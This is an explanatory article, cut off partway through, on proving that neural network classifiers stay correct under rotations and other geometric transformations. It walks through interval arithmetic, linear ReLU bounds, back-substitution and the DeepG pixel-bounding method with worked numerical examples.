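# Certifying neural networks against rotations and other geometric transformations with linear bounds

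## What it means to certify a network against a rotation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "runway". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants are learned from labeled examples. A network that labels a picture correctly can mislabel it after a small rotation, and networks that recognize objects in laser scans have the same weakness. Geometric certification is the attempt to rule out such errors by proof. Certifying a network on an input means proving that it gives the correct answer for every transformation in a stated range, such as every rotation between −30° and 30°.

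Much of the demand for certification comes from industries that need a regulator's approval. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) want to verify networks that detect the runway while an aircraft lands. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) prove results about small camera movements, with a runway classifier as their case study.

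### Scores, margins and the property to prove

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the three coordinates of each point in a laser scan. The list then passes through layers. A linear layer computes Wz + b from its input z, so each output is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant. An activation function usually follows and acts on each number separately. The most common one, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last linear layer outputs one score per class, and the network's label is the class with the highest score. ReLU's kink at zero makes the network hard to analyze, because without the ReLUs each score would be a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, whose extreme values over a box of inputs are easy to find.

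The network gives input x a score s_c(x) for the correct class c and a score s_i(x) for each rival class i. The margin against i is s_c(x) − s_i(x). If a picture of a 3 gets 4.1 for "3" and 2.6 for "8", its margin against "8" is 1.5. The network labels x correctly exactly when the margin is positive against every rival.

A transformation such as a rotation depends on a few numbers, its transformation parameters θ. For a plain rotation θ is one angle; for a shift it is two distances. With T(x, θ) for the transformed input, the property to prove is:

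```
s_c(T(x, θ)) − s_i(T(x, θ)) > 0
for every θ in the range and every rival class i
```

Certification can also be seen as a search for the worst case. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), treats it as a minimization problem. For each rival class, one finds the smallest margin over all permitted inputs, and if these margins are all positive, the network is robust on those inputs. The permitted inputs in *SoK* are images with pixel noise. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) poses the same problem for rotated, shifted, scaled and sheared images.

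Each certificate applies to a single input. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) distinguish local safety, which holds for a given input, from global safety, which holds for all inputs and is much harder to establish. A certificate for one photograph of a stop sign covers every rotation of that photograph within the range, but no other photograph. Researchers therefore report a certified rate, the share of test inputs for which the proof succeeded.

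### Why trying many angles is not a proof

The obvious check is to rotate the picture by many angles and see whether the network labels it correctly each time. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, did this with a standard network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The network labeled 92.6% of the unrotated test images correctly, and 75.4% after a random rotation of up to 30° either way. When they tried 31 evenly spaced angles on each image and counted it only if the network got all 31 right, accuracy fell to 24.7%.

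Testing those 31 angles does not rule out failures between them. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted which angles fool a classifier of ImageNet photographs, the bad angles were scattered, with good stretches between them, rather than in one solid block that a fine enough grid would catch. So a network can classify an image correctly at 10° and 12° but not at 11°. A finer grid narrows the gaps between tested angles but doesn't close them. Following the gradient toward worse angles, the standard way to find harmful pixel noise, also works badly here. With rotations and shifts combined, it reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 62.7%, while a plain grid reduced it to 2.8%.

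Testing does amount to a proof in one setting, where the system rounds pixel positions and brightness values to whole numbers. Many neighboring angles then produce exactly the same picture, so only finitely many different pictures remain. Pei and colleagues calculated that for an image of 299 × 299 pixels and rotations within ±2°, at most 95,496 angles cover every case. Their method needs no access to the inside of the network, so they could run it on commercial vision services. However, it takes up to tens of thousands of runs per image for a range of four degrees, and the proof no longer holds if pixel values are not rounded. Balunović, Baader and colleagues work without rounding in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, the 2019 paper that introduced the DeepG method. One image then has uncountably many rotated versions, so testing cannot cover them all.

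### Why small pixel changes are the wrong model

Most research on certification has dealt with a different threat, in which an attacker may change each pixel independently by at most a small amount ε. The permitted images form a box around the original, usually called a "ball". These methods could in principle be reused for rotations by choosing ε large enough for the ball to contain the rotated images.

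The ε needed to cover a rotation is too large for certification to succeed. In an example from Durand and colleagues, one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign goes from black to white and then to gray as the camera turns by 10°. A ball that contains all these pictures must let that pixel take nearly any brightness. Since ε is the same for all pixels, every other pixel can vary as much, so the ball also contains pictures of other signs and plain static. No useful network gives all of them the same label. A rotation can change many pixels a lot, but the changes all depend on one angle, whereas the ball lets all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image change independently.

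Resistance to pixel noise does not by itself make a network resistant to rotation either. Engstrom and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against pixel noise. At the worst of the 31 angles, it classified 21.0% of images correctly, slightly fewer than the ordinary network.

### Enclose, push through, check

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021), which presents the 3DCertify system, divides certification into three steps that the other linear-bound methods share.

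1. Enclose all transformed inputs in a simple set.
2. Push that set through the network layer by layer, each time computing a set that contains everything the layer could put out.
3. Check the margins on the final set. If the lower bound of the margin is positive for every rival class, the proof is complete.

The enclosure is a relaxation, meaning that it contains every rotated input and also some inputs that no rotation produces. If the network classifies everything in the enclosure correctly, it classifies every rotated input correctly. Some extra inputs are unavoidable because the enclosures are convex, so they contain the straight line between any two of their members. For example, the midpoint between an image of a digit at 0° and the same digit at 30° shows both versions overlaid at half intensity. No rotation of the digit produces this image, but the verification must still cover it.

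The amount of excess in an enclosure depends on its shape. The simplest enclosure gives each pixel or coordinate its own interval, with constant lower and upper limits. Batten and colleagues point out that even a small geometric transformation can make these intervals wide. Linear bounds reduce the excess by making each pixel's limits vary with θ, which captures some of how the pixels change together.

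The enclosing step handles the geometry and the pushing step handles the network, so different programs can do them. Lorenz and colleagues compute the enclosure themselves and pass it to existing verifiers, which carry linear bounds through the layers. For the final check, Cohen and colleagues write the condition as the lower bound of the correct score minus the upper bound of the rival's score. Bounding the difference directly can give a tighter result, since the correct score may not be lowest at the same θ where the rival's is highest.

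### Interval arithmetic on one rotated point

Interval arithmetic is the method of calculating with ranges instead of single numbers that takes the least computation. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower limits to the sum of their upper limits: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. ReLU turns [a, b] into [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

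Rotating the point x = 1, y = 1 about the vertical axis by an angle θ between 0° and 90° gives it a new y-coordinate of x sin θ + y cos θ, which here is sin θ + cos θ. Sine and cosine both lie in [0, 1] over this range, so interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for the sum. The true range is about [1, 1.41], because the sum is 1 at 0° and 90° and peaks at 45°. The computed interval is too wide because interval arithmetic bounds the sine and cosine separately, even though both depend on the same θ. Its lower bound of 0 would require both to be zero at once, which happens at no angle.

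Suppose a very small classifier has the margin y − 0.5. The margin's true minimum is 0.5, so the classifier is robust, but the interval calculation gives a lower bound of −0.5, which is too loose to prove it. Splitting the range in half gives tighter bounds. Between 0° and 45° the cosine is at least 0.71, so the margin is at least 0.21. Between 45° and 90° the sine is at least 0.71, which gives the same bound. The margin is therefore positive on both halves, which proves that the classifier is robust over the full range.

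### Sound, incomplete, and what a failed proof means

A bound is sound if it holds for every θ in the range and not only for sampled values. The interval [0, 2] above is loose but sound. For whole proof methods, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey from the standpoint of formal verification, has a matching pair of definitions: a method is sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. Linear-bound methods are sound and incomplete. A positive lower bound on the margin settles the matter. A negative one leaves it open, because either some θ really does change the label or the bound is too loose, and the number alone does not reveal which. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Lorenz and colleagues call a robust input without a proof a false positive, and Li and colleagues call the same thing a false negative.)

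Testing can show that the network is wrong by finding a θ that produces a wrong label. It therefore gives an upper bound on the fraction of images that are robust, while certification gives a lower bound. Balunović and colleagues tested a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 random rotations within ±30° on each image. None of the correctly classified images failed. Intervals certified 7.1% of those images and linear bounds certified 87.8%, which left 12.2% with neither a counterexample nor a proof.

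Cohen and colleagues later settled that case by certifying the same digits over the same ±30° range in pieces. With 6° pieces, the proof succeeded for 86 of 100 images. With 1° pieces, it succeeded for 98, which is every image that the network classifies correctly without rotation. All twelve failures had come from loose bounds, because the network classifies those images correctly at every angle in the range.

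Incomplete methods leave some provable cases unproven so that they can finish on larger networks. Even for pixel noise, the exact problem is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues explain, and the running time of the known complete methods can grow exponentially with network size. Reluplex, an early complete verifier, handled networks with five inputs and about 300 neurons (the numbers that a layer computes), according to Pei and colleagues. The small MNIST network in the DeepG experiments has 9,618 neurons.

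### Pixels are resampled, points move

Rotating an image keeps the pixel grid fixed and changes the brightness at each pixel. To find a pixel's new brightness after a rotation by an angle θ, the program rotates the pixel's position back by θ. The resulting point in the original image usually lies between four pixels, and the program blends their values (bilinear interpolation). As θ grows, this point moves across the original image, and the interpolation formula changes each time the point enters a new grid cell. The brightness of one pixel as a function of θ therefore has kinks and can rise and fall several times within a few degrees.

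A point cloud is an unordered set of points in space that represents an object, such as a laser scanner produces. It has no grid, and the network takes the coordinates themselves as inputs. A rotation about the vertical axis sends (x, y, z) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z). This involves no blending, and each new coordinate is a smooth function of θ that depends on only one original point. All points share the same θ, so one angle determines all 192 coordinates of a rotated 64-point cloud. The objection to independent changes therefore applies here as well, because a small box around every point lets the points move relative to one another in ways no rotation would.

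### Two ways of counting the certified rate

Papers differ in the denominator they use for certified rates. Balunović and colleagues pick 100 test images, discard those the network misclassifies before any transformation, and report the share of the rest that they can certify. Lorenz and colleagues likewise report a share of correctly classified objects. Cohen and colleagues, who call their method Super-DeepG, divide by all test images, so their certified rate cannot exceed the network's ordinary accuracy.

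The 86 certified digits are 86% of the 100 test images and 87.8% of the 98 that the network classifies correctly. This difference is small, but it grows as accuracy falls. For rotations of CIFAR-10 images within ±10°, the DeepG paper reports a certified rate of 87.8%, while Cohen and colleagues reran DeepG on that task and report 65%. The results agree because both correspond to 65 certified images out of 100, of which 74 were classified correctly. The first rate divides by 74 and the second by 100.

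When a network is inaccurate, its certification rate can be much lower as a share of all images than as a share of correctly classified images. Balunović and colleagues certified two larger CIFAR-10 networks against rotations within ±2°, with rates of 91.1% for ResNet-Tiny and 82.2% for ResNet-18, both as shares of correctly classified images. ResNet-Tiny has an accuracy of 83.8% but ResNet-18 only 40.2%, so the rates as shares of all images are roughly 76% and 33%.

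## Carrying linear bounds through the layers of a network

The interval bounds on the rotated point were too loose because they no longer depended on θ. With linear bounds, each input pixel or coordinate has a lower and an upper bound of the form aθ + b. Every neuron in the network needs bounds of this form too, or the dependence on θ is lost again. Linear layers preserve the form because a weighted sum of linear bounds is also linear, but ReLUs generally do not.

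*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. Both are verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network classifies every input in a given set correctly, and they handle ReLUs in nearly the same way. Both groups worked mainly on pixel noise. Singh and colleagues also certified rotated digits, but they enclosed each pixel in a constant interval and made up for the looseness by cutting the range of angles into small pieces. DeepG introduced pixel bounds that vary with θ later in 2019.

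### Two lines around a ReLU

Let z be the input to a ReLU, and suppose the verifier has already computed limits l ≤ z ≤ u that hold for every θ in the range. There are three cases.

- If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is inactive and its output is 0 for every θ.
- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active and its output is z itself.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable. Its output is 0 for some values of z and z for others, so no single straight line describes it.

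The first two cases are exact. In the third, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two lines:

```
λz  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  u(z − l)/(u − l)      with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1
```

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph lies below it in between. The lower line, λz, passes through the origin and never rises above the graph, because λz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. For l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1). Its largest error is at z = 0, where it gives 0.75 and the true output is 0. Narrowing the interval [l, u] reduces this error.

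Any λ between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound. Singh and colleagues use 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The area is ½u(u − l) for λ = 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) for λ = 1, so λ is 1 when the interval lies mostly on the positive side and 0 when it lies mostly on the negative side. Zhang and colleagues use the same rule, except when the two areas are equal. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, always made the lower line parallel to the upper one. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the adaptive choice let Zhang and colleagues certify 26% more pixel noise than Fast-Lin could.

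ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z are both true, and together with the upper line they form a triangle, the tightest convex enclosure. Singh and colleagues keep only one of the two lower lines per neuron to limit the number of bounds. If they kept both, a later neuron that adds up p unstable ReLUs would have 2^p possible lower bounds for the sum, because each ReLU could contribute either line.

The same idea works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, where the bounding lines are chords and tangents. Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers, needs its own relaxation.

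### Back-substitution

A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, v + Σ wⱼrⱼ. To bound this sum from below, the verifier replaces every rⱼ by one of its two lines, and the sign of the weight determines which. With a positive weight, the sum is smallest when rⱼ is small, so the lower line goes in. With a negative weight, the sum is smallest when rⱼ is large, so the upper line goes in:

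```
v + Σ wⱼrⱼ  ≥  v + Σ max(wⱼ, 0) · (lower line of rⱼ)
                 + Σ min(wⱼ, 0) · (upper line of rⱼ)
```

For an upper bound, the verifier swaps the two lines. In both cases, the right-hand side is now a weighted sum of the ReLUs' inputs. Each of those inputs is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier substitutes those sums, collects terms and repeats the replacement one layer further back. This process, called back-substitution, ends when only the network's inputs are left.

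A small network from Singh and colleagues shows why it is worth the trouble. The inputs a and b each lie in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes p = a + b and q = a − b, which both lie in [−2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable and their upper lines are 0.5p + 1 and 0.5q + 1. The next layer contains the neuron r = ReLU(p) + ReLU(q). Each ReLU is at most 2, so interval arithmetic gives r ≤ 4. Back-substitution gives

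```
r  ≤  (0.5p + 1) + (0.5q + 1)
   =  0.5(a + b) + 0.5(a − b) + 2
   =  a + 2  ≤  3
```

The input b cancels because it appears in p and q with opposite signs. The true maximum is 2, so this bound exceeds it by half as much as the interval bound does. The same layer also contains s = ReLU(p) − ReLU(q). The weight on ReLU(q) is negative, so an upper bound on s uses the upper line of ReLU(p) and the lower line of ReLU(q), which is 0 in this example. This gives s ≤ 0.5a + 0.5b + 1 ≤ 2.

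Cancellation also matters when comparing the network's outputs. The two outputs here are ReLU(r) + ReLU(s) + 1 and ReLU(s). If the verifier bounds them separately, the first is at least 1 and the second at most 2, which only guarantees that their difference is at least −1, so the proof fails. If it instead treats the difference as one more neuron, ReLU(s) cancels before the verifier replaces it with a linear bound. This leaves ReLU(r) + 1, which is at least 1, so the proof succeeds. For a classifier, the verifier therefore back-substitutes the margin over each rival class separately.

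The lines around a ReLU depend on l and u, so the verifier has to work through the network in order. It bounds the inputs to the first ReLUs and chooses their lines. Then it back-substitutes from the second layer to get l and u there, chooses that layer's lines, and continues in the same way until it has bounded the margin.

For a rotated object there is one more step at the bottom. Each coordinate or pixel has its own lower and upper limit in θ, and the same sign rule selects between them. The transformation thus behaves like an extra first layer whose only input is θ, and the margin ends up with a lower bound Aθ + B. Over a range from θ_min to θ_max, a linear function is smallest at one of the ends:

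```
smallest value of Aθ + B  =  Aθ_min + B   if A ≥ 0
                             Aθ_max + B   if A < 0
```

With several parameters, such as three rotation angles, each is set to whichever end of its range gives the lower value. This evaluation is exact, so all of the looseness comes from the earlier linear bounds on the transformation and the unstable ReLUs. The result is sound because every replacement can only lower the expression. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic could in principle push a bound slightly too high. Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to remain sound despite rounding, and they point out that Fast-Lin and Reluplex do not.

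### What it costs

In a network with L layers of n neurons each, back-substitution from one neuron passes through up to L layers and, at each one, multiplies a row of n coefficients by an n × n matrix of weights. This takes about n²L operations per neuron, as Singh and colleagues state. Since nL neurons need limits, the whole network takes about n³L² operations, the figure Zhang and colleagues give for CROWN. The number of operations therefore grows fourfold when the depth doubles and eightfold when the width doubles.

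Carrying linear bounds through a large network takes a lot of computation, but it is feasible. On a single processor core, CROWN needed about a minute per image for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. Reluplex can take several hours on a network with 300.

Like backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, back-substitution runs from late layers to early ones. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) explains why back-substitution is much more demanding in both time and memory. Backpropagation usually starts once, from the small last layer, while back-substitution starts from every layer, including convolutional layers that can have orders of magnitude more neurons than the last one.

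A verifier can reduce the computation by stopping the substitution a few layers back and inserting the stored limits l and u of the neurons it has reached. It can also compute all the intermediate limits with interval arithmetic and use back-substitution only for the margin. Both shortcuts widen the intervals [l, u], which makes more ReLUs unstable and puts the lines around them further apart.

### From layers to arbitrary graphs

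Early implementations handled particular kinds of network, and each new design required deriving the bounds again by hand. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents auto_LiRPA, a program that makes this manual derivation unnecessary (LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis"). The program treats a network as a computational graph, in which each node is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and the arrows show which results feed into which operations.

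Each type of operation has a rule that converts a linear bound in terms of its output into one in terms of its inputs. Three kinds of rule cover most networks: one for weighted sums, one for nonlinear functions of a single number, and one for nonlinear functions of two numbers, such as a product. auto_LiRPA starts at the output and applies the rules backward along the arrows. Many modern networks contain shortcuts, so a node may feed several later ones. auto_LiRPA then adds up the coefficients from all of them before moving on to the node's own inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that the result is sound for any graph without loops.

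The program can also run forward, writing each node's bounds directly in terms of the graph's inputs as it goes. The cost then grows with the number of varying inputs rather than the number of outputs. That should suit rotations, where the only varying input is the angle. The drawback is that forward mode replaces each ReLU by its lines before the later weights come into play, so terms that would have canceled may no longer do so. Xu and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output, whose true range is about [−33, 18.9]:

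| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −56 | 32 |
| Forward mode | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backward mode | −42 | 24.3 |

The differences can be much larger in real networks. Xu and colleagues tested a Transformer that classified movie reviews as positive or negative with 82% accuracy on test sentences. When an attacker could replace one word with a synonym, interval arithmetic certified 0.6% of all test sentences, forward mode 60.6%, and a combination of forward and backward mode 65%. However, none of the three methods certified more than 1% on an LSTM, an older type of network.

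For geometric certification, the main advantage of a graph is that it can include the transformation. Cohen and colleagues added image rotation to auto_LiRPA as a custom operation with its own rule, so a user can put it in front of a network like any other layer. The graph can also include calculations that follow the network. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, studied controllers that steer simulated machines from camera images, including a machine with two linked arms that each turn by their own angle. They bounded every pixel by linear functions of the machine's state, then carried the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. The resulting bounds enclose every state the machine can reach in the next step.

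The choice between these verifiers seems to matter less than the bounds they are given. Lorenz and colleagues gave DeepPoly and auto_LiRPA the same linear bounds on rotated point clouds, for angles within ±1°. DeepPoly certified 97.8% of the correctly classified objects and auto_LiRPA certified 95.7%.

### Two points that turn together

A point cloud with only two points is enough to show what θ contributes. Place one point at (1, 0) and the other at (0, 1), and rotate both about the origin by θ between −0.2 and 0.2 radians, about 11.5° either way. The first point moves to (cos θ, sin θ) and the second to (−sin θ, cos θ). Suppose a tiny classifier uses the first point's y-coordinate, y₁ = sin θ, and the second point's x-coordinate, x₂ = −sin θ, and that its margin is

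```
ReLU(y₁ + 0.5) + ReLU(x₂ + 0.5) − 0.9
```

Both ReLUs stay active over the whole range, so the margin equals sin θ + 0.5 − sin θ + 0.5 − 0.9. The sines cancel, leaving a positive margin of 0.1 at every angle, so the classifier is robust.

Interval bounds put both coordinates in [−0.199, 0.199]. Each ReLU output is then at least 0.301, and the margin is at least 0.301 + 0.301 − 0.9, or −0.297 without intermediate rounding. This bound is negative, so the proof fails. For the margin to be that low, the first point would have to turn clockwise by 0.2 while the second turned counterclockwise by 0.2.

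For linear bounds, the verifier needs two lines around the sine. Near zero, sin θ is close to θ, and the standard formula for the error of such an approximation limits the difference to ½ × 0.2² × sin 0.2, which is just under 0.004. So y₁ lies within 0.004 of θ, and x₂ lies within 0.004 of −θ. Both ReLUs are active, so they pass these bounds on unchanged:

```
margin  ≥  (θ − 0.004 + 0.5) + (−θ − 0.004 + 0.5) − 0.9
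        =  0.092
```

The θ terms cancel just as the sines did, and the proof succeeds. The only loss is 0.008, twice the error of the approximation.

This example is easy because no ReLU is unstable. Changing both offsets from 0.5 to 0.1 makes it harder. The ReLU inputs, z₁ = y₁ + 0.1 and z₂ = x₂ + 0.1, now both range from l = −0.099 to u = 0.299, so each ReLU is off for part of the range and on for the rest. Suppose we want an upper bound on ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). The true maximum is 0.299, which occurs at either end of the range, where one ReLU is at its highest and the other is off. Interval bounds give 0.597 because they allow both ReLUs to reach 0.299 at once.

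Linear bounds use the upper line for both ReLUs. Its slope u/(u − l) is 0.752, so

```
ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)  ≤  0.752 (z₁ + 0.099) + 0.752 (z₂ + 0.099)
                     ≤  0.752 (θ + 0.104 + 0.099) + 0.752 (−θ + 0.104 + 0.099)
                     =  0.305
```

That is only 0.006 above the truth, and even this small excess comes from the lines around the sine. The lines around the ReLUs add nothing to it, because they touch the ReLU's graph at l and u, which is where the true maximum occurs. (The calculation takes l and u from the exact range of the sine. If the verifier takes them from the bounds θ ± 0.004 instead, the result is 0.310.)

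The same setup shows why the slope of the lower line matters. The true minimum of the sum is 0.2. Here u is larger than |l|, so DeepPoly and CROWN both set λ = 1, which gives a lower bound of 0.192. Fast-Lin's parallel line would give 0.144. With λ = 0 the bound would be 0, no better than the interval bound.

The method also works when the terms don't cancel exactly. If the second offset is 0.15 instead of 0.1, the two upper lines have different slopes and a term of −0.126θ is left over. The verifier evaluates this term at a single angle for the whole sum and gets an upper bound of 0.355. The true maximum is 0.349, and interval arithmetic gives 0.647. Bounds written in θ are tighter because they preserve the values' shared dependence on the angle, which intervals discard.

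Linear input bounds also certify more than intervals on real point clouds. Lorenz and colleagues compared the two on PointNet, a standard network for point clouds, using objects of 64 points and splitting the range of angles into 2° pieces for certification. For rotations of up to 20° in either direction about the vertical axis, intervals certified 70.7% of the correctly classified objects and linear bounds certified 96.7%. For rotations about two axes, by up to 5° in either direction, intervals certified 6.5% and linear bounds certified 89.1%.

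## Bounding a transformed image: the DeepG method

For the two rotating points, the bounds on each coordinate came from a standard formula because each coordinate was a sine. No such formula exists for the brightness of a pixel in a rotated image, because the brightness depends on the picture as well as the angle, and its graph has kinks. The DeepG method of Balunović and colleagues fits a line to the brightness at a few sampled angles, then proves how far the line has to move to bound the brightness at all other angles.

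### How a transformed pixel gets its value

After mapping a pixel's position back into the original image, the program blends the four pixels around that point by bilinear interpolation. It can then multiply the result by a contrast factor α and add a brightness offset β.

The four pixels are the corners of a square cell. If the point lies a fraction s of the way across the cell and a fraction t of the way up, the blended value is

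```
(1 − s)(1 − t) · lower left   +   s(1 − t) · lower right
   + (1 − s)t · upper left    +   st · upper right
```

The four weights always add up to 1. If contrast and brightness vary along with the angle, α and β are transformation parameters too and belong to θ.

Balunović and colleagues use a handwritten digit as their running example. Its pixels sit at odd coordinates, with the origin in the middle of the image. To find the value of the pixel at (5, 1) after a rotation by −45°, the program rotates that position back to (2.83, 4.24). This point lies in the cell spanning 1 to 3 horizontally and 3 to 5 vertically, so s = 0.91 and t = 0.62. The original pixel at (3, 5) therefore gets 57% of the weight and the one at (3, 3) gets 35%. The new pixel value is about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

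As θ grows from 0 to π/4 radians (45°), the point that determines the same pixel's brightness moves along an arc through the original image. It starts at (5, 1), passes through the pixel at (5, −1) when θ is about 0.395, and then enters a different cell, where the formula blends different pixels. This change puts a kink in the graph of brightness against θ. The brightness is 0.98 at θ = 0.1, 0.97 at 0.2 and 0.92 at 0.4, just past the kink. It then drops much faster, to 0.79 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.7. Between kinks the graph is smooth but curved, because the formula multiplies s and t, which depend on the sine and cosine of θ.

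### Bounding one operation at a time

A transformation is a short calculation made of sines, cosines, products and sums. Bounding these operations one at a time, as one would for a network, adds some looseness at each step. Shifting a plain white patch shows how quickly this looseness adds up.

Suppose the patch moves by up to one pixel in each direction, so s and t each range from 0 to 1. All four original pixels have brightness 1, so the blended value is always exactly 1. Interval arithmetic puts each of the four weights in [0, 1] and their sum in [0, 4]. Linear bounds on the separate products are not much better. The product st is 0 at s = t = 0 and 1 at s = t = 1, so any linear upper bound must be at least ½ at the midpoint s = t = ½. The product is also 0 at the other two corners, so any linear lower bound must be at most 0 at the midpoint. The same is true of the other three products,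 so the sum's upper bound at the midpoint is at least 2 and its lower bound is at most 0. Bounding the whole expression at once would give upper and lower bounds of 1.

Singh and colleagues, who wrote the DeepPoly verifier, bounded rotation with intervals, one operation at a time. Their interpolation method differs slightly from the bilinear one. It weights each nearby pixel by one minus its distance to the point, or by zero if it is more than one pixel away, and divides the weighted sum by the total weight. To tighten the bounds, they considered every cell the point might fall into and bounded the result there in two ways, by interval arithmetic and by the range of the pixel values being blended, then kept the values that satisfied both bounds.

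A test on one image of a 3, with pixel noise of up to 0.001 and rotations from −45° to 65°, shows that the intervals are loose for two reasons. One attempt cut the range of rotations into 10,000 pieces, bounded each pixel on every piece, and merged the results into a single box for the verifier. The limits on each pixel were quite precise, but the proof failed because a box that holds all those rotations also holds a great many other images. Another attempt gave the verifier 220 separate boxes, one per half degree, without cutting the half degrees any further. It failed because interval arithmetic was too loose on some of the pieces. Combining the two approaches, with 220 boxes that each merged 300 smaller pieces, made the proof succeed. It took about eight minutes for the one image.

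Linear bounds should help with both problems. Their most general form, Polyhedra, allows any number of linear constraints between any of the variables, but its worst-case running time is exponential in the number of variables, and every pixel adds a variable. Balunović and colleagues therefore built a restricted version with one lower and one upper linear bound per quantity, as in DeepPoly, and wrote their own rules for sums and products. They used this version as a second baseline, alongside intervals, but it still bounded the transformation one operation at a time.

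*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) introduced Semantify-NN, which writes the transformation as extra layers in front of the classifier. θ then becomes the network's input, and an existing verifier can check the combined network. This works well for changes of color and lighting. For example, the only nonlinear step in changing brightness and contrast is clipping values to between 0 and 1, which ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) does exactly.

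Rotation is much harder to bound this way. The weight of one original pixel in one rotated pixel is zero at most angles and rises to as much as 1 within a narrow range. Straight lines fit such a spike badly, even over a range of only 2°. Mohapatra and colleagues found they would need about 40,000 pieces for good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a separate run of the verifier for each piece.

Their remedy is implicit splitting. The verifier cuts the range of θ into pieces and computes each neuron's limits l and u on every piece. It then takes the lowest l and the highest u for each neuron and uses them to draw one set of lines around the activation functions for all the pieces. Computing the matrices of coefficients, the step of back-substitution that takes the most computation, then happens once instead of once per piece. The table gives the average angle up to which they could certify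 an image, each time against one randomly chosen rival class. The last column is the average angle at which a grid search found an error, so no sound method could certify more than that.

| Network | No splitting | 10 implicit pieces | 0.5° pieces with 100 implicit pieces each | Error found at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.63° | 2.5° | 46.2° | 51.4° |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.006° | 0.033° | 14.8° | 37.5° |
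| Traffic signs, 4 layers | 0.041° | 0.21° | 31.5° | 33.4° |

With enough splitting, the results come close to the limit on two of the three networks. But the pieces in the fourth column are effectively 0.005° wide, and without them the method certifies almost nothing on color photographs.

### The best line under a curve

DeepG treats the whole transformation, including interpolation, as one function p(θ) for each pixel instead of handling the intermediate operations separately. It splits the range of θ into a few pieces and, on each piece, looks for the best lower and upper lines around the function. With two parameters the lines become planes, and with more they become hyperplanes.

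"Best" means that the region between the two lines has the smallest possible area, or volume if there are several parameters. The lower and upper line don't affect each other, so DeepG can find them one at a time. For the lower line wθ + b, the problem is:

```
minimize     the average of  p(θ) − (wθ + b)  over the piece
subject to   wθ + b ≤ p(θ)  for every θ in the piece
```

The average of p(θ) does not depend on the line, and the average of a straight line over an interval is its height at the midpoint. So the best lower line is the one that is highest at the midpoint of the interval while staying below the curve everywhere.

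The requirement "for every θ" is difficult to meet because it imposes infinitely many conditions on a curve with kinks. Balunović and colleagues first find a line that satisfies the conditions at a few sampled angles. They then bound how much the line violates the conditions at other angles, and lower the line by that bound.

### Step 1: a line through samples

DeepG picks N values of θ at random and computes the pixel's brightness at each. It then solves the problem above over these samples instead of the full range of θ. This reduced problem is a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum under finitely many linear conditions, and standard software can solve it exactly.

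The five samples for the pixel at (5, 1) are the ones given earlier:

| θ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 1.07 − 0.90θ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The solution is 1.07 − 0.90θ, the line through the first and last samples. Cohen and colleagues give a short proof that the best lower line must touch at least one sample, because a line strictly below all of them could move up a little and reduce the average gap. Super-DeepG, their faster version of the method, uses this fact to replace the linear program with a direct formula. For the same five samples, the upper line is 1.02 − 0.25θ, which passes through the second and third.

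The lower line is not sound yet. At θ = 0 its value is 1.07, but no pixel is brighter than 1, so the line is at least 0.07 too high there.

### Step 2: bounding the largest violation

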